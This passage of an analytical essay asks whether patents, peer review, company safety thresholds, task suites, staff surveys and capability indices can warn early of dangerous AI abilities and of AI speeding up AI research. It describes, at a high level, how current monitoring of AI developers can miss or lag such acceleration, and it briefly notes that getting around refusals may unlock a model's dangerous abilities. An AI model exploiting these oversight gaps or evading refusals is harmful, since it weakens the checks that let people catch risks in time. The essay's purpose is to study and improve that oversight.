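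The patent office continues to examine an application while it is under a secrecy order. Even if the examiner concludes that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, the office will not grant the patent until the government lifts the order. So an invention can meet every requirement for a patent and still never appear in a count of patents.

About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained from the patent office. The office has typically issued around a hundred new ones a year, or roughly one for every 5,000 applications at the current rate of filing. That is too few to affect most statistics about patents. But the government chooses those inventions because it thinks they are dangerous, so they matter a great deal to anyone who uses patents to look for dangerous research.

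Cryptographers have received secrecy orders on their inventions. In 1978 the US patent office imposed one on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after public protests.

Most secret research never reaches a patent application. Applicants must explain their inventions publicly, which would ruin many attacks by letting defenders prepare. A company that finds a faster way to train its AI models may also prefer to keep it secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same scheme as RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered RSA independently in 1977, published it and patented it. Cocks's work on one of the most important inventions in cryptography was missing from the public record for more than twenty years.

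### Dual-use review

Some journals check whether a paper could help people do harm. Biologists call research dual-use if people could use it for harm as well as good. In 2003, editors of journals including *Science* and *Nature* agreed that an editor should ask for changes to a paper, or refuse to publish it, if the likely harm outweighs the benefit.

Their best-known case began in 2011, when the two journals were considering studies of how bird flu might spread between mammals. A board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details of the methods. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board supported full publication of one paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6. The journals published both.

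Well-informed people who had read the same papers disagreed about who else might use the work, and reviewers' opinions of the science didn't settle that question. The review also came very late, after the researchers had done the experiments.

Few journals have had much practice at reviewing dangerous research. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals in 2011, and of the 155 that replied, only 12 had a written policy on dual-use research and nine had reviewed any in the previous five years. More journals may have policies now, but those policies still depend on an editor or reviewer noticing the danger.

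If a journal refused an AI-written paper for being too dangerous, outsiders probably couldn't tell the decision from any other rejection. Someone counting acceptances would then treat unusually powerful research as a failure.

### Merit without hazard

Even when a result is public, an institution's opinion of it doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The discoveries in cryptography differ in both respects.

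| AI-assisted work in 2026 | New method? | Published? | Systems at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA factoring records | No | Yes | Old ones with short keys |
| Attacks on HAWK and reduced AES | Yes | Yes | None in use |
| Weaknesses announced on December 5 | Yes | No | Some that protect the internet, though not immediately |

Both sets of results were published, but the editors of a cryptography journal would probably be more interested in the attacks on HAWK and AES than in the factoring records. The attacks required new ideas, whereas the records mostly required good engineering. The factoring records matter more to someone still using a 1,024-bit key.

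Most good research is harmless, so an AI system could have an excellent record without posing much risk. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct physics answers included calculations about black holes that nobody could use as a weapon. The ACL reviewers who scored Zochi's paper on jailbreaking were right to ignore hazard, because their job was to judge quality, but this means a paper on translating poetry could have received the same score.

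### Does general skill predict dangerous skill?

One could object that this doesn't matter much, because a system that is good at research in general is probably good at dangerous research too. Its harmless papers would then be a warning even if nobody published the dangerous ones.

The more closely general research skill and dangerous skill are correlated, the better the first warns of the second. Suppose we could score every system on both, and both scores followed bell curves. The table gives the chance that a system is more than one standard deviation above average in dangerous skill.

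| Correlation between the skills | System with average general skill | System two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 84% |

A correlation of 0.8 between general and dangerous skill would make general skill a useful warning, though one in 20 average systems would still be dangerous. But acceptances measure general skill only roughly. If a system's record of acceptances has a correlation of 0.6 with its general skill, its correlation with dangerous skill is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, assuming that the errors are unrelated. That is close to the middle row, where a system with a very impressive record has a 50% chance of being dangerous.

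The correlation should be strongest when the dangerous task uses the skills that ordinary research tests measure, when the system can check its own progress, and when the task requires no difficult physical work. Breaking codes meets all three conditions. It takes mathematics and programming, and a program can often test whether an attack works.

The evidence from this field mostly supports the objection. The companies' unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography while AI was also solving famous mathematical problems. Eisele reports that in November a research version of Claude proved that two important classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. OpenAI's Astra solved three Erdős problems in August, and by the start of September the company had described the model's hacking ability as "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers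 ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.

Richard Ren and colleagues looked at more models in *Safetywashing* (2024) and found that those with higher general scores also tended to do much better on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This is decent evidence that dangerous knowledge comes with general ability. But some of the correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so it may be less useful for comparing two models from the same month. Answering questions is also much easier than carrying out the work.

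The objection seems weakest in biology. The models in Active Site's trial could answer hard questions about biology, but they did not help novices finish the laboratory work at a detectably higher rate. Developers can also weaken the correlation by removing dangerous material from the training data. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is less reliable, because someone who gets around the refusals may still be able to use the model's dangerous abilities.

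A high general score is therefore a good reason to test a system for dangerous abilities, especially in computing, but a low score doesn't justify skipping the tests. The agents in the shadow evaluations were good engineers, even though their research judgment was poor. Setting the factoring records took much more engineering than research judgment, because people had already chosen the target and the algorithm was decades old. An agent that can't write an acceptable paper may therefore already be a good enough engineer to help someone who knows exactly what they want to attack.

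## Can these benchmarks warn that AI is speeding up AI research?

Staff at AI companies spend much of their time on the same kind of engineering that produced the factoring records. If AI systems take over this work, each generation of models can help build the next. AI research automation means using AI systems to develop new ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main reason to watch for faster AI research, which is that it could make every other danger, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that new risks could appear faster than the company's oversight can identify them. For example, two months of safety testing may be enough if a new generation of models arrives once a year, but not if one arrives every four weeks.

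Governments have the same worry, and they depend heavily on what companies tell them. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The California law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger rule to the US Congress on November 30. After training a breakthrough model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

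### The thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each said in advance how much research automation would make them change what they do. Google DeepMind's threshold is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
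| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Pursue a public list of safety goals, including logs of all critical AI development |
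| Google, "acceleration" | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a written safety case before risky uses |
| Google, "automation" | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with still stronger security |

Some responses are firmer than others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the goals on Anthropic's list "ambitious but achievable", and under Anthropic's policy they are not hard commitments.

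The companies accept two main kinds of evidence: tests of what a model can do and data on how fast the company itself is progressing. Google uses the second kind for AI research but not for weapons, because it says outsiders may try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help with weapons from a model. Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is a fair guide to what its models make possible there.

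None of the thresholds is defined in terms of publication, patents or replication. OpenAI does test replication with PaperBench, a benchmark it built, and reported scores on it in the system card (the safety document published with a new model) for GPT-5.

The thresholds are rather vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "superhuman" research scientist clearly enough and for deciding for itself whether a model is one. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

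### Why papers and patents warn late

Institutional judgments, such as the number of machine-learning papers that AI systems get accepted, would give a slow warning. Suppose a new model doubles a company's pace of research in January. The company submits one of the results to NeurIPS in May and gets a decision in September. By then, the company has made as much progress in eight months as it would have made in sixteen at the old rate.

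Patents are even slower. A US application normally stays secret for 18 months, and Koza's controller patent took more than two years. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that institutions change over years while models improve over months. By the time a patent is granted or a paper is accepted, the company has usually stopped using the model that produced the work.

Much of the work never reaches a reviewer. Companies compete on training methods, and Anthropic reserves the right to remove technical details about them from its public risk reports. A company that leaves these details out of a risk report is unlikely to submit them to a conference. The most important results may be the least likely to appear, as with the withheld discoveries in cryptography. A review backlog can also delay results that nobody wants to hide. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their agents for a few weeks and estimate that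 reviewing the output properly would take them months.

Reviewers also care little about the engineering that makes research faster. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it said the system had found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. The system had also sped up part of the code that trains Gemini, cutting training time by 1%. A reviewer would probably find a 1% saving dull, but a company can accumulate many such savings. Google had been using the data-centre improvement for more than a year before announcing it.

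The alarm could also go off for no reason, for example if developers simply submitted more papers.

### How much engineering alone can do

Suppose engineering takes up 60% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster while everything else stays the same. A ten-week project had six weeks of engineering and four of other work. It now takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 weeks, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

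1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Engineering's share of the time | Engineering 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

An AI system could speed up AI research without ever writing an acceptable paper. The graders rejected the papers from the agents in the shadow evaluations, but those agents might have been very useful if a good researcher had chosen the experiments.

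The figure of 2.2 depends on assumptions, most importantly that the company has the same number of chips as before and that enough of them are idle to run the extra experiments. If the chips were already busy 80% of the time, the company could run at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many experiments of the same size. People would then finish their code sooner but wait longer for chips. AI could raise this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, which is also engineering.

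The estimate also assumes that all six weeks are people's work. If half of that time were spent waiting for programs to run, only the other three weeks would shrink, and the project would take 7.3 weeks, a speed-up of 1.4 times.

Checking AI's output also takes time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 British and American scientists. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. In the example, spending a quarter of the 5.4 weeks saved on checking would take about 1.35 weeks and reduce the speed-up from 2.2 to 1.7.

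The formula could also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same kinds of project. If engineering becomes much quicker, they may switch to projects that need a lot of it and achieve more in the same time.

A company whose research goes 2.2 times as fast could still be below the thresholds. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power and better algorithms each triple a company's effective resources in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean getting two years' gain in one, or 81-fold. If algorithms improve 2.2 times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, the gain is

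3 × 3^2.2 ≈ 33-fold

which is about 1.6 times the old rate. Algorithmic progress would have to go three times as fast to reach the threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

OpenAI's fivefold threshold is further away. If engineering is 60% of the work, making it instant would speed up the whole by a factor of only 2.5, so AI would also have to take over much of the other 40%. These are reasonable emergency thresholds, but a company could get a large and useful speed-up before reaching one.

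### Task suites and task length

A task suite is a set of research jobs, such as making a training program run faster, that a model attempts and a program scores. Suites are quick and repeatable, so a company can test a model before anyone else uses it, but they stop being useful once models do too well on them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, so those tests were no longer useful for ruling out that it had reached the threshold.

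AI systems still fall short on harder tests, such as Hong's at Epoch AI, but a benchmark suite can't easily show how much faster a company is working. A model that fails the judgment tasks and passes the engineering ones could still produce the 2.2 in the example. A system may also score below its real ability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can finish. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The strongest current models often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more.

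This is probably the easiest capability measure to understand, but it becomes imprecise when it matters most, because there are few very long tasks to test on. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. A 50% success rate is also too low for work that nobody checks. And the tasks have clear goals, whereas much of a research project is working out what the goal should be.

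### Asking the staff

When its tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 people it asked thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is no longer informative about today's AI. There's less reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

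Staff may also have reasons to skew their answers, since their employer's share price and legal duties depend on how capable its models are. Still, a survey can pick up things a test would miss, such as whether people trust a model enough to let it work unsupervised overnight.

### How much of the code AI writes

The most widely quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Huxiu reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures between 80% and 90%.

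Only 11.9% of requests to merge new code at Google DeepMind were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

Neither number gives the speed-up. A person counts as involved whether they type one correction or spend three days on a redesign. Suppose all requests used to take equal effort and the autonomous ones now take no human time. If the rest take as long as before, engineering is only 1/0.881, or 1.14, times as fast. If the rest take half as long, it is 2.3 times as fast.

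The share of code is also near its maximum, so it can rise by less than nine percentage points even if AI's contribution to research grows tenfold. The share of autonomous requests has more room and would be a better number to watch, although a company could increase it by splitting easy work into many small requests.

### Google's index and its chief's remarks

The most direct approach is to measure AI progress and look for a change in its speed. Google combines test results into an internal capability index and compares new models with the index's past trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google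 attributed to more computing power and investment.

About six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also connects self-improvement with the company's faster releases.

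The two statements may both be true. In the article, recursive self-improvement means AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than that overall progress is faster. AI could also be making a large contribution that the index doesn't show. Huxiu argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Suppose the pace would have halved without AI, and AI doubled it again. The graph would be a straight line, and Google would correctly report no acceleration, even though half of its progress now depended on AI.

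The two statements also have different audiences. A company has an interest in telling regulators that it is below a threshold and telling customers that its AI is improving itself. The October finding is better evidence because it comes from a formal assessment backed by data, but Google made both statements.

An index also needs time to show a change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it normally rises 10 points a year and individual models score up to 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the extra gain after three months is 2.5 points, which is within the usual variation between models. After six months it is 5 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. By then the company has had half a year of doubled progress, but this warning would still come sooner than one based on conference or patent office decisions.

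Even a clear rise has several possible causes, including more chips, more staff and a change in the tests. Because of this, Anthropic's threshold requires it to be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. Progress must also be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could easily dispute the cause.

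### What outside evaluators can see

All of these measures depend on data that only the company has, so it matters who else can see that data. The critique of OpenAI's threshold pointed out that the GPT-5.5 system card named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Similarly, Google's Argon report has a section on independent testing for each of its three kinds of misuse, but none in its assessment of AI research risks.

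Public institutes can test models themselves, but they may publish much later. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute covers models released up to October 2025. Testing a model also can't show how much faster a company works with it.

Independent evaluators' access has improved a good deal since October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They publish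 independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic's written policy is weaker than its current practice. It requires a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. It also requires a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public. Outsiders must review a report if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and has cut important information from the public version. They would see nearly everything and have 30 days to comment in public. Until Anthropic reaches that conclusion, outside review depends on its own choice or on a request from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company.

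Embedded evaluators could look at records that no reviewer or patent examiner sees, such as how long projects take, how many experiments fail and how often people have to step in. They could also ask the company to run an experiment that would be better than any of the current measures. The company would withhold its newest model from a random half of its projects for a month, and the evaluators would compare how much progress each half made. If the model made research 2.2 times as fast, the company would lose about 27% of that month's output, so it might well refuse.
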